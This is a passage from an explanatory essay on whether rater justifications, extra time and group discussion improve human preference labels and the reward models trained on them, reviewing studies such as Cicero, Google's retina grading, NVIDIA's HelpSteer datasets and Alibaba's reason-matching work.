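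The test material makes these results look better than they would on an ordinary project. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, which is where voting does worst. The right answer to all 20 was "true", so accuracy was just the share of workers who said "true". The experiment could not show how often an argument would persuade people of a connection that did not exist.

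Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) noticed that even simple concepts are hard to define completely in advance, so honest workers interpret the guidelines differently, and a company that screens for "bad" work may reject good work. Their system, *Revolt*, uses workers' written disagreements to find the unclear concepts and leaves the company to settle them afterwards. On a preference project, such a system might collect all the pairs in which a friendly answer contains a small error, so that the company could make one decision about them instead of having raters argue over each pair separately.

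### Live argument in pairs

A worker may already have rejected a stored argument for a reason its author didn't anticipate, and the fixed text can't address that reason. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, therefore had workers argue live. Workers passed a quiz on the rules and learned to tell good arguments from bad ones. Each then judged all the sentences alone and gave written reasons. The system paired people who had reached different answers and showed both sets of reasons in a chat window. Either person could end the chat by reporting that the pair agreed or never would.

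The task was the one from MicroTalk, with 23 hard sentences. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who chatted, and by 6.8 points among 12 workers who only read a stored counterargument. But a chat took each worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading and responding to a stored argument. Each pair also earned a dollar in bonuses for a chat, enough to pay for ten more labels with written reasons. Some of the chat group's larger gain may have come from the extra time, since no group spent that long rethinking each sentence alone.

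Workers who changed their answer usually did so because an argument had convinced them (79% of cases), though in 18% of cases they had learned something about the rules. This suggests that better training could achieve some of what discussion does more cheaply. Someone who learns a rule in one chat can also apply it to sentences they never discuss.

A second experiment used a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Players had to find a word related to one of the positive clues and none of the negative ones. In a practice puzzle, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". The answer is "card", because a business is like a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Accuracy among 12 workers rose from 56 of 84 answers (66.7%) to 83 of 84 (98.8%).

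There was no comparison group that did the puzzles without a chat, and workers earned extra if their final answer was right. Still, the improvement is too large for a second look to explain much of it. These puzzles suit discussion unusually well, because a player who has missed the nautical meaning of "knot" will recognise it at once when someone mentions it. The date in the deposit letter is similar, because once one rater thinks of counting the days, anyone can confirm the count.

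Workers also carried arguments from one chat to the next. In 16% of the successful chats about sentences and 10% of those about puzzles, someone explicitly repeated a point from an earlier partner. This helps a good argument reach everyone, but a plausible mistake could spread the same way. After a few rounds, several pairs who agree may all be relying on one person's opinion.

### Discussion in groups of three

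None of this shows whether people learn from the discussion or just from discovering that others disagree. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) separated these two effects. Its 316 main participants labelled short texts alone, then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They exchanged comments under pseudonyms in two rounds an hour apart. Each then gave a final answer privately, and could call the case "irresolvable" instead of picking a side.

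In smaller comparison groups that did the same task without talking, 26 people saw who had agreed and disagreed with them before answering again, and 24 simply answered again. On sentences about where people had lived or died, only discussion made workers detectably more accurate, but the comparison groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit from either alternative. The researchers also left out answers of "irresolvable" when they scored accuracy, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

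When groups split two to one, the original majority view prevailed about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their design discourages groupthink, the tendency to suppress doubts in order to agree. But the remaining cases include those that stayed unresolved, so the lone dissenter persuaded the others less often than the figure might suggest.

Contrary to common advice, groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree than groups in which one person wrote much more, and they were less likely to be right when they did agree. Perhaps someone with a decisive point explains it at length while the others need only a line to accept it. Raters can therefore have equal standing without writing equal amounts. They do need to be able to say "I still disagree" without repercussions, which the pseudonyms and private final answers made easier. In the GlobalLogic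 consensus meetings, by contrast, raters had to leave with matching answers.

### Chess groups and crowds of small groups

Chess puzzles can show what a group gains and loses by consulting, because a computer can rank every move. For *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), players working alone chose from five possible moves, discussed the position by text in groups of two to five, and then chose again individually. The researchers recorded 321 discussions. A player scored 1 for the best move, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average group score rose from 0.473 before discussion to 0.552 after.

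Although the average score rose, discussion often didn't help. Scores rose in 157 discussions, fell in 114 and stayed the same in 50. In 52 cases, the best move started as a minority choice and ended as the group's most common one. In 60 others, at least one player had found the best move at the start but the group settled on something else. Scores rose by an average of 0.41 in those 52 cases and fell by an average of 0.17 in those 60, which is partly why discussion helped overall. In 11 cases, groups settled on a best move that nobody had chosen alone.

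The same data can be used to test whether agreement indicates quality. Among the discussions that left players more united, scores rose in 143 and fell in 102. A company that inferred improvement from the rise in agreement alone would have been wrong in about four out of ten of those cases.

Groups gained more when their members' initial answers differed widely in quality. Starting with different moves made no difference by itself, presumably because members whose moves are all bad have nobody to learn from. Gains were largest on tactical puzzles, where a player can demonstrate a forced sequence that wins a piece or delivers checkmate. They were smallest in endgames, where they may have been zero on this measure. Players who disagreed with the most talkative member were more likely to switch to that person's move when it was the best one and when the person gave more reasons. These are correlations,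 and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without talking, so some of the average gain may come from extra thought.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues made a better comparison in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). More than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires estimated figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on a number. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

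This seems to contradict the Zurich experiment, but the two differed in ways that probably matter. The Zurich students saw only numbers, while people in Buenos Aires could explain how they had reached theirs. Someone who has no idea how tall the Eiffel Tower is may know how tall a ten-storey building is, and the group can work from there. The Buenos Aires groups also stayed separate, so a persuasive mistake in one could not reach the others, and averaging across groups could cancel it out. The shared chat rooms that OpenAI and Anthropic ran for their raters do not have this separation, so a useful clarification reaches everyone quickly, but so does a misreading that goes unchallenged.

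### Specialists who discuss until they agree

Grading medical images is closer to difficult preference work, because the graders have years of training and still disagree. Diabetic eye disease, for example, can first appear as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Google researchers Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade 1,958 retinal photographs of people with diabetes on a five-point scale. The specialists then discussed every image on which they had differed until they reached full consensus.

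Compared with the final consensus, each specialist had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and a majority vote of the three caught 88.1%. Discussion added the remaining 11.9%. The specialists rarely raised false alarms, and discussion moved grades up more often than down, as one would expect if one doctor had seen a small bulge that the others overlooked.

However, the standard in this comparison is the specialists' own consensus, so their discussions could not score less than 100%. No biopsy or later diagnosis confirmed that consensus. The figures would have looked much the same if the most forceful of the three had won every argument.

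Two details support the view that the discussions corrected errors. First, many disputes were about dust spots and lens marks that look like disease. These recur in the same place from image to image, so doctors can confirm them by comparing photographs. Second, when the researchers gave Google's image-reading model sharper images, its score for detecting disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 (where 1 is perfect) when measured against the consensus grades, but barely rose when measured against the majority vote. The consensus grades apparently reflected small features that are really in the photographs. The model's results are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had used other consensus grades to choose its settings.

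Discussion also changed what the grades meant. The official definitions were unclear in places, such as whether an eye with many haemorrhages counted as moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions, and many disagreements then disappeared. They said they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Some of the consensus is therefore a new convention among three people, and another three might have chosen different definitions. When Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, they found 193 disagreements. Missed bulges accounted for 36% of them, and lens marks and similar flaws for 20%. Another 16% were about which of two kinds of spot was present.

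The researchers had specialists discuss only some of the images. They trained their model on more than 1.6 million images without consensus grades and used 3,737 images with consensus grades to tune it. A company with a limited budget for consultation could likewise spend it on the labels it uses to check the others.

### Questions of taste and value

To test whether discussion resolves only mistakes, Schaekermann and colleagues had some groups decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, a matter of interpretation, and others decide where people had lived. Workers disagreed more about sarcasm, but once they talked, they were at least as likely to reach agreement about it. Agreement after discussion is therefore poor evidence that a question had a right answer.

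Some of those agreements were real corrections. One worker reread a review and realised the whole thing was a joke. The researchers also gave workers a financial reason to agree by offering 50 cents to every group that unanimously reached the correct answer. In other cases, people reported that everyone had a different idea of sarcasm. Agreement was much less likely when group members called the case subjective or blamed a vague definition. But they gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may conclude that the question is subjective.

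Questions of value often contain a factual part that discussion can settle. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, studied how people label language that demeans autistic people. One sentence in the study is hard to judge alone, but the surrounding sentences show that the writer is alluding to the false claim that vaccines cause autism. An annotator who recognises the allusion can point it out and the others can confirm it, though they may still disagree about how offensive the sentence is.

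Rizvi's annotators first labelled sentences independently over several rounds. In a joint session, they then relabelled sentences together in three ways: on a fixed scale, by answering a series of questions whose answers a program turned into a score, and by putting the sentences in order. They also simplified the set of labels during the session, so consultation changed the question as well as the answers, much as it did among the retina specialists. Merging two categories is sensible if raters keep confusing them because the distinction is unclear.

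Merging categories also raises agreement automatically, since two people who chose "mild" and "severe" now both say "offensive". Rizvi allowed for this by reducing the labels from each scheme to yes or no before comparing agreement. Raters on a preference project may adopt a new rule during a discussion, such as letting warmth break ties between equally accurate letters. The company then has to relabel the earlier pairs, or the dataset will mix labels based on different criteria.

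### A language model that asks the questions

A chatbot could take part in a consultation without voting, by asking raters what they have considered. This might avoid some social pressure, since a rater has no colleague to please. But the chatbot's questions would still direct the rater's attention, so "Have you checked the date?" and "Which letter would the landlord rather receive?" could lead the same rater to different labels. If the chatbot asks every rater the same question, any bias in that question will affect all of them.

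In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), researchers used disagreements between language models to get help from experts in different ways. Two experts had spent six months labelling what tutors did in recorded lessons, meeting weekly to discuss their disagreements and improve their written guidelines. The researchers had six language models apply the experts' earliest guidelines to 6,595 remarks and picked out those on which the models disagreed most. In one version, a model used these remarks to write six questions about each category, and the experts answered without seeing the remarks or the models' labels. In another, the experts labelled disputed remarks and explained why. A model then rewrote the guidelines using what the experts had said.

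| Guidelines that the language models followed | Match with the two experts' consensus labels |
|---|---|
| Written by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |

Questions thus did slightly better than six months of meetings, and explained examples did better still, using only a few hours of expert time. But the experts already knew the task well, so their answers may have drawn on conclusions from earlier discussions. The low figure for their own guidelines also suggests that the two had left much of what they agreed on unwritten. Because the consensus labels served as the answer key, the experiment can't show whether the experts' discussions had improved on their first judgments.

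Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could identify when to intervene in a live discussion. They gave three models the beginning of a chess conversation and asked what kind of contribution should come next, such as requesting a reason or suggesting that the group explore another move. In 35% of 60 cases, the best model chose the same kind of contribution as a helpful human player had made, compared with 17% for always giving the same answer. Other contributions might have been just as useful, so this is a weak test of skill. Neither study had a model question people about a choice they were making and then measured the effect on that choice.

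### What the final label hides

Suppose three raters compare the letters about the deposit. Two prefer Answer 1, the warm one, and the third prefers Answer 2. They discuss it and all record the same label. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| What happened in the discussion | First labels | Final labels |
|---|---|---|
| The third rater had counted the days and showed the others that the date in Answer 1 was wrong | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
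| The third rater had counted the days but gave in to a more confident colleague | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| The date in Answer 1 had already been corrected, and the third rater, who likes brisk letters, went along with the others | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the company stores only the final labels, all three discussions look like perfect agreement. The company can't distinguish a rater who gave up a correct answer from one who gave up a personal preference. It also can't tell that the group reversed its majority verdict after the third rater pointed out the date, the only case in which discussion did something a vote could not.

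Comparing the first and final labels shows where discussion changed the result, and a one-line reason shows why. If the reason is "30 days from 3 March is 2 April", anyone can check it, and the company can safely use the final label. If the reason is that tenants should stay on good terms with their landlords, the final label reflects what one group found persuasive. The company would then do better to train on the original two-to-one split, which records that some people like a brisk letter.

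If a rater gave in without a reason, repeating the comparison in private may not show what happened. A rater who had counted the days and one who just likes brisk letters may both return to Answer 2, so the company would also have to ask why they chose it.

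## What reward models gain from these labels

Extra effort by raters can affect a reward model in three ways. It can change the labels, as when a discussion leads raters to switch their preference from a warm letter about a deposit to a dry one. A company can also use raters' written reasons to decide which labels to keep or how much weight to give them, or it can train a model on the reasons. Researchers can test both uses of written reasons on an existing dataset, but they have to hire raters again to test whether extra effort changes the labels.

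### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer Answer 1, and hurried raters would choose the same way except that 15% of their labels come out reversed at random. Answer 1 keeps 85% of its own votes and picks up 15% of its rival's:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

The score difference that a reward model learns falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to ln(0.78/0.22), about 1.27. Answer 1 still wins, as it would at any rate of random error below 50%. The errors do more damage to strong preferences than to weak ones:

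| Careful raters who prefer Answer 1 | Share after 15% random errors | Score difference, careful labels | Score difference, labels with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

This compression can matter when a reward model weighs one fault against several others. Suppose 99% of careful raters reject an answer with a dangerous medicine dose, and 75% reject one with a clumsy sentence. If penalties add up, an answer loses 4.60 points for the dose and 3.30 for three clumsy sentences, so the clumsy answer scores higher. With the random errors, the penalties are 1.68 and 2.19, so the dangerous answer scores higher. The errors reverse the order of these two answers, which raters never compared, without changing the order of any pair they did compare.

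Labeling errors that favor one kind of answer can reverse a reward model's ranking. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers, and 15% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the shorter answer still gets 57% of the votes. If every error favors the longer answer, the shorter one gets 45%, and its score advantage falls from 0.41 without errors to −0.20.

Collecting more labels can make up for random errors, but not for errors that annotators share. If annotators' true preferences between two answers split 60 to 40, and 15% of labels are wrong at random, a company needs about twice as many labels as it would without errors to be equally sure which answer is ahead. Extra effort that removed all those errors would therefore save money if it less than doubled the cost of a label.

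### Training on pairs that divide raters

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports an early experiment at Google on how agreement in the training data affects a reward model. The experiment used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had published with its 2020 project. The 22 raters had split 11 to 11 on one pair and had all chosen the same summary on another. The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample.

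The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 other comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn superficial lessons from pairs with unanimous verdicts, because one summary is so obviously worse. They also measured how well the models' scores correlated with experts' ratings of news summaries, where 1 is a perfect match. For choosing important content, the model trained on the spread reached 0.74 and the high-agreement model 0.51. For sticking to the article's facts, the figures were 0.35 and 0.75. A company that keeps only the pairs its raters agree on might therefore get a reward model that is better at judging factual accuracy but worse at judging which content is important, though these results come from small training sets on one task.

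Gooding and Mansoor's experiment sorted existing pairs by how much the raters agreed, without changing how the raters worked. The results can help a company choose which pairs to train on, but they can't show what happens when the same pairs are labeled more carefully. If the raters had discussed every pair until they all agreed, there would have been no differences in agreement to sort by.

### How NVIDIA collected reasons with its labels

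The chip company NVIDIA has published more than most about training on human reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe a dataset for which three to five raters from the contractor Scale AI judged each pair of answers. Each rater worked through three steps:

1. Score each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
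2. Choose the better answer and say whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The form had no tie, only an option to reject both answers as invalid.
3. Justify the choice in a free-text box.

The instructions ranked following the user's request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They told raters to search the internet when unsure of a fact and to pick the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied.

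The justifications averaged four sentences, or roughly 100 words. About 85% of them opened with the verdict, as one would expect from people defending a choice they had already made. Some raters wrote that the answers were equally good, although the form had just required them to pick one, so their labels record a preference they said they didn't have.

The researchers then filtered the labels in three steps, the first two of which they later reused for the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference. They kept the three closest labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. So most of the high agreement in the finished dataset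 came from filtering after the raters had finished.

The filters seemed to help the reward model. NVIDIA tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer counts as better. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers put the most divided 10% of pairs back, and to 92.3 when they also used every rater's label instead of the closest three. They conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset is better than a larger, noisier one. But the gaps are small, and the researchers reported the saved version of each model that scored best on RewardBench, so the drop from 92.7 to 92.3 could easily be luck.

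RewardBench also can't measure what reward models lose through filtering. Every pair in it has an official winner, so it doesn't penalize a model for ignoring disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models already ignore such disagreement. Suppose two of three raters call the warm deposit letter slightly better, and the third, who has counted the days, calls the dry one much better. Their labels of −1, −1 and 3 span four points, so NVIDIA's rule would drop the pair, and the reward model's training data would leave out this example of the mistake.

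A gentler approach is to keep a label but count it for less. NVIDIA multiplied the usual training penalty by the strength of the preference:

penalty = −m × ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. This weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. The researchers think it helps partly because raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight. Response times could in principle supply such weights without asking the rater anything, but Kaufmann and colleagues found them uninformative on the one large set of chatbot comparisons they tested.

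### Labels with and without the justification

NVIDIA also tested whether the text of the justifications was worth training on. The researchers trained a language model to read both answers and either name the better one or write a justification that ended in a verdict. Only the text that the model had to produce differed, not the prompts or answers. RewardBench includes a category of harder conversations, which pair a good answer with a better one, and a reasoning category of mathematics and code.

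| What the model learned to write | Overall | Harder conversations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| One sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Full justifications, up to three per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Full justification, one per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |

Training on the raters' explanations made the model slightly worse overall. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations. They add that the dataset was small, with about 6,600 pairs, and that more structured explanations might give a different result.

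The breakdown makes the result less discouraging for the use of written reasons. Most of the drop in performance appeared as soon as the model had to write a sentence instead of only a verdict, before it had any detailed reasons to learn. The drop was concentrated in mathematics and code, which general conversations hardly prepare a model for. The model with three justifications per pair did best on the harder conversations, which most resemble what the raters had judged.

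The order of the text may also have made the justifications less useful. Most raters stated their verdict first and then defended it. NVIDIA moved the verdict to the end, so the model learned to reach a verdict from reasons that the rater may have thought of only after deciding.

None of these models both wrote justifications and scored each answer separately. NVIDIA's ordinary reward models, which learn only to produce a score, beat all of them, at 91.5 or higher. More importantly, every rater had written a justification, so even the "verdict only" model learned from the labels of people who knew they had to explain themselves. If explaining improved those labels, it helped all the models being compared. The experiment therefore measures how much a model gains from the text of the justifications, but can't show whether writing them improved the raters' labels.

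### A benchmark score that did not last

In October 2024, NVIDIA's best reward model from this project scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others. Seven months later, Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer3-Preference and called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest models. Top scores had passed 95%, and some pairs contained clues to the right answer. In mathematics, for instance, correct solutions displayed their results in a different format from incorrect ones.

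The former leader scored 70.7 on RM-Bench, where researchers insert small errors into good answers and then vary the length and formatting. It chose correctly about 92% of the time when the right answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, but did worse than chance when the wrong answer had that advantage. The labels may not have caused this, since the model could have learned to favor length before it was trained on them, but telling raters to prefer the shorter of two tied answers evidently did not correct it.

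HelpSteer3-Preference, which is over four times the size of its predecessor, asked raters for shorter justifications and barred them from using language models. NVIDIA trained one reward model on the English and programming data, labelled by Scale AI's raters, and another on the multilingual data, labelled by raters at the firm Translated. When both answers were short, the two models chose correctly 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the right one short, the English and programming model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

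Both groups of raters had to justify their choices, so requiring justifications does not by itself prevent a reward model from being swayed by length. The two sets differ in raters, languages, prompts and difficulty, any of which could explain the gap. The reward model that was more easily swayed by length also produced the chatbot that scored higher on Arena Hard, 87.0 against 69.8. But Arena Hard uses a language model to compare chatbots' answers, and such judges often favour longer ones.

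Instructions to raters affected the reward model more predictably. NVIDIA asked the programming raters, professionals who wrote a reason for every choice, to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their labels learned to value what the raters had been told to value, and it scored 54.8%, close to chance, on one test of telling working code from broken code.

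### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no questions

NVIDIA's next attempt, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), started with raters' comments of 50 to 250 words on the strengths and faults of each answer. A language model converted each comment into principles that an answer either meets or fails, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words in the comment that supported each one. Three volunteers checked 126 of these principles, and a majority agreed with the conversion in 88.9% of cases.

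The researchers kept a principle only if every other rater of that answer had raised something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Looser and stricter versions both gave worse reward models, presumably because the looser one let in more mistakes and the stricter one left only a third as much data. Like McDonnell and colleagues' filter for excerpts, the rule discards correct observations that only one rater makes. If only one rater in three notices a wrong date, for example, the rule removes "accuracy: no".

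The new reward model takes a request, an answer and a principle as input. Its score is how much more likely it is to output "yes" than "no". NVIDIA compared it with an ordinary reward model trained on preference labels for the same requests and answers. JudgeBench, the second test, contains pairs of correct and incorrect answers on knowledge, logic, mathematics and code.

| | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, wrong answer longer or fancier | JudgeBench |
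|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Principles, chosen to suit each part of the test | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Principles, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |

The gain on pairs where style misleads is large, and it remains in the last row. More labels can't fix this kind of shared error, but a stated reason seems to help because it shows what the rater was responding to. The overall gain is less certain. In the middle row, the researchers gave the model instructions on what to look for in each part of the test, which the ordinary reward model didn't get. With one principle throughout, the advantage on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0. Labels alone also did better when NVIDIA trained on selected parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, scoring 82.4 on RM-Bench with the multilingual part and 73.7 on JudgeBench with the English and programming part.

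Chatbot training gave a clearer result. On a newer version of Arena Hard, training with the principles raised a chatbot's score from 44.0 to 55.6, while a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model scored 47.5.

### Reasons that no rater wrote

Reasons written by people are expensive, so some researchers have a language model write them. Just, Jin and colleagues (*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, 2024) took two public datasets and had a small model, Mistral 7B, explain why the chosen answer was better. They then trained the same model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and also trained it to produce the explanations.

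On one dataset, a chatbot trained the ordinary way on 9,000 pairs beat the starting model in about 60% of comparisons. Training with explanations reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. It also cut the chatbot's average answer to less than a fifth of the length. Ordinary training had produced a long-winded chatbot even though the chosen answers in the dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The chatbot trained with explanations apparently learned to be concise from them, since they described conciseness as a virtue.

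General explanations, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and directness, worked faster than detailed ones that pointed to specific passages. Just and colleagues think this is because the same few qualities recur across pairs. This is efficient if people want those qualities, but it could also lead a chatbot to overvalue whatever is easiest to name, as Wilson and Schooler's students seem to have done when judging jams.

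This work provides little evidence about what raters contribute by explaining their choices. Mistral was given the label and generated a justification for it, so the explanation can't reveal anything about the labeller's reasons beyond what was already in the label and the answers. In the second dataset, the labels also came from a model, GPT-4, and another OpenAI model judged the results, so human raters were hardly involved at any stage.

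The study suggests that bad reasons are worse than none. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations among different pairs, the chatbot trained on them won fewer than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the original explanations. A chatbot trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10%. Raters who paste in filler would therefore do more harm to a company that trains on rationales than to one that only stores them. However, these tests corrupted every explanation, and a few bad ones among thousands would do much less harm.

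Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, found a further problem with reasons written after the verdict. They trained a model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. One version was trained on its own attempts to favour reasoning that led to the dataset's label, which GPT-4 had supplied, over reasoning that did not. Another was trained to imitate explanations written by a model that had been given the label. The two did equally well on pairs like those in training, but on RewardBench the first scored 81.9, while the second did worse than the model had before this training.

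Mahan and colleagues suspect that the borrowed explanations were too different from what the model would have written itself. Human justifications have the same drawback, and most of those in HelpSteer2-Preference also start from the verdict. This may partly explain why imitating them did not help.

### Whether models choose for the reasons people give

A reward model can pick the same answer as a rater for a different reason, and the labels alone do not reveal this. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a February 2026 study from the Chinese company Alibaba, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had GPT-5 split raters' explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate, specific reasons and drop vague praise, then kept examples with three to seven reasons. Each model under test had to list five reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model matched these one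 to one with the human reasons. The score is the average share of human reasons that the tested model also gave.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The rater preferred the second set and gave four reasons, including that the first set never named the app and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second set. The larger model, o3, counted the characters and identified the missing name, matching three of the rater's four reasons. The smaller model cited the second set's emoji and the claim in its heading to be under 100 characters, matching none of the rater's reasons.

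The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same reasons a second rater would list. Chen and colleagues' finding that people have stable, personal ways of explaining a label suggests that a second rater might also score well below 1. The limit of five reasons also lowers scores, since a model can match at most five of seven. A listed reason may not be what produced the verdict, whether it comes from a model or a person. The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. Models that chose equally well could differ by almost half in the reasons they matched, and the ranking stayed much the same on creative writing that other people had annotated.

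The researchers then trained reward models on the same data in two ways. One earned a reward for the right verdict. The other earned it only to the extent that it also gave the human reasons, with more credit for putting them near the top of its list:

reward = (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) × (score for matching reasons, from 0 to 1)

| | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
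| Match with human reasons (0.25 before training) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| The same on creative writing (0.24 before training) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| RM-Bench, larger model | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, larger model | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons less like people's. The share of reasons that praised the model's choice without comparing it to the alternative rose from 18% to 62%. Such one-sided praise almost vanished when the model was also rewarded for matching people's reasons. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work either, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had listed.

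Human reasons improved Alibaba's reward model, but in HelpSteer2-Preference they made NVIDIA's slightly worse. The studies used different models and training methods, so several things could explain the difference. The most plausible is that NVIDIA's model had to reproduce a rater's sentences, while Alibaba's had to find the same faults but could describe them in any words. On creative writing, the Alibaba model's match with human reasons barely rose, so most of what it learned about reasons may apply only to the kinds of tasks it trained on. A chatbot trained with this reward model still improved at creative writing, scoring 69.1 against 62.0.

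*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also claims that asking for reasons makes raters more careful, and cites earlier annotation projects, including HelpSteer3. Every rater in HelpSteer3 wrote reasons, so it can't show how careful they would have been without writing them.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies had raters label the same pairs both with and without a rationale, extra time or consultation, and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. McDonnell and colleagues collected both sets of labels, for web pages, but didn't train a reward model on them. HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to the training comparison, because NVIDIA had both scores and choices for the same pairs. Reward models trained on only the scores or only the choices were about equally good (93.0 and 92.7), and one trained on the scores and then the choices reached 93.7. But the same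 people gave both in one sitting, after the same amount of thought.

A direct test could take 5,000 pairs and randomly assign raters to four groups with the same instructions and hourly pay. One group would only choose, one would write a reason before choosing, one would have to spend twice the usual time, and one would label alone and then discuss disagreements. A fifth set of labels would come from raters who only choose, with as many raters per pair as the budget of the most expensive of the four groups allows. At seven minutes a pair, labeling every pair once would take about 580 hours and cost roughly $8,700 at $15 an hour, the typical pay in the union's survey. Experts would cost several times more.

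The hard part is deciding how to grade the resulting reward models. If the test labels come from raters who wrote reasons, the model trained on such labels has an unfair advantage. A fair test would need at least three parts:

- pairs with a planted error, in which the wrong answer is the longer or more charming one
- choices by people who asked the question themselves, made without explaining and repeated some weeks later
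- unused labels from each group, to see how well every model predicts every group's choices

Even then, small effects would be easy to miss. If two reward models disagree on 10% of test pairs, reliably detecting a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy takes about 2,000 pairs.

If effort mainly removes mistakes, models trained on careful labels should do better on all three parts than models trained on hurried labels. They should even be better at predicting the hurried raters' majority verdicts, because both sets of labels measure the same thing and the careful ones have less noise.

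If effort changes what annotators prefer, each reward model should best predict the preferences of the group that labelled its training data. The model trained on labels given with reasons should detect more planted errors, because these are easy to describe. It should be no better at predicting users' own choices, and worse when those choices depend on tone or charm. A model trained on labels that annotators discussed should give the highest scores to the responses that are easiest to argue for.

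People who would rather pay for more raters would expect a reward model trained on the fifth set to match or beat the others at predicting users' choices, and to be much better at predicting which pairs people disagree on. Their case is weakest on the planted errors, because if most quick raters miss the wrong date, a reward model trained on labels from ten of them per pair will miss it too.

The group that discusses its disagreements would supply two sets of labels, one from before the discussion and one from after. Comparing reward models trained on each set would show what the discussion added. Any company that already holds consensus meetings could make this comparison now if it has kept the labels from before discussion.
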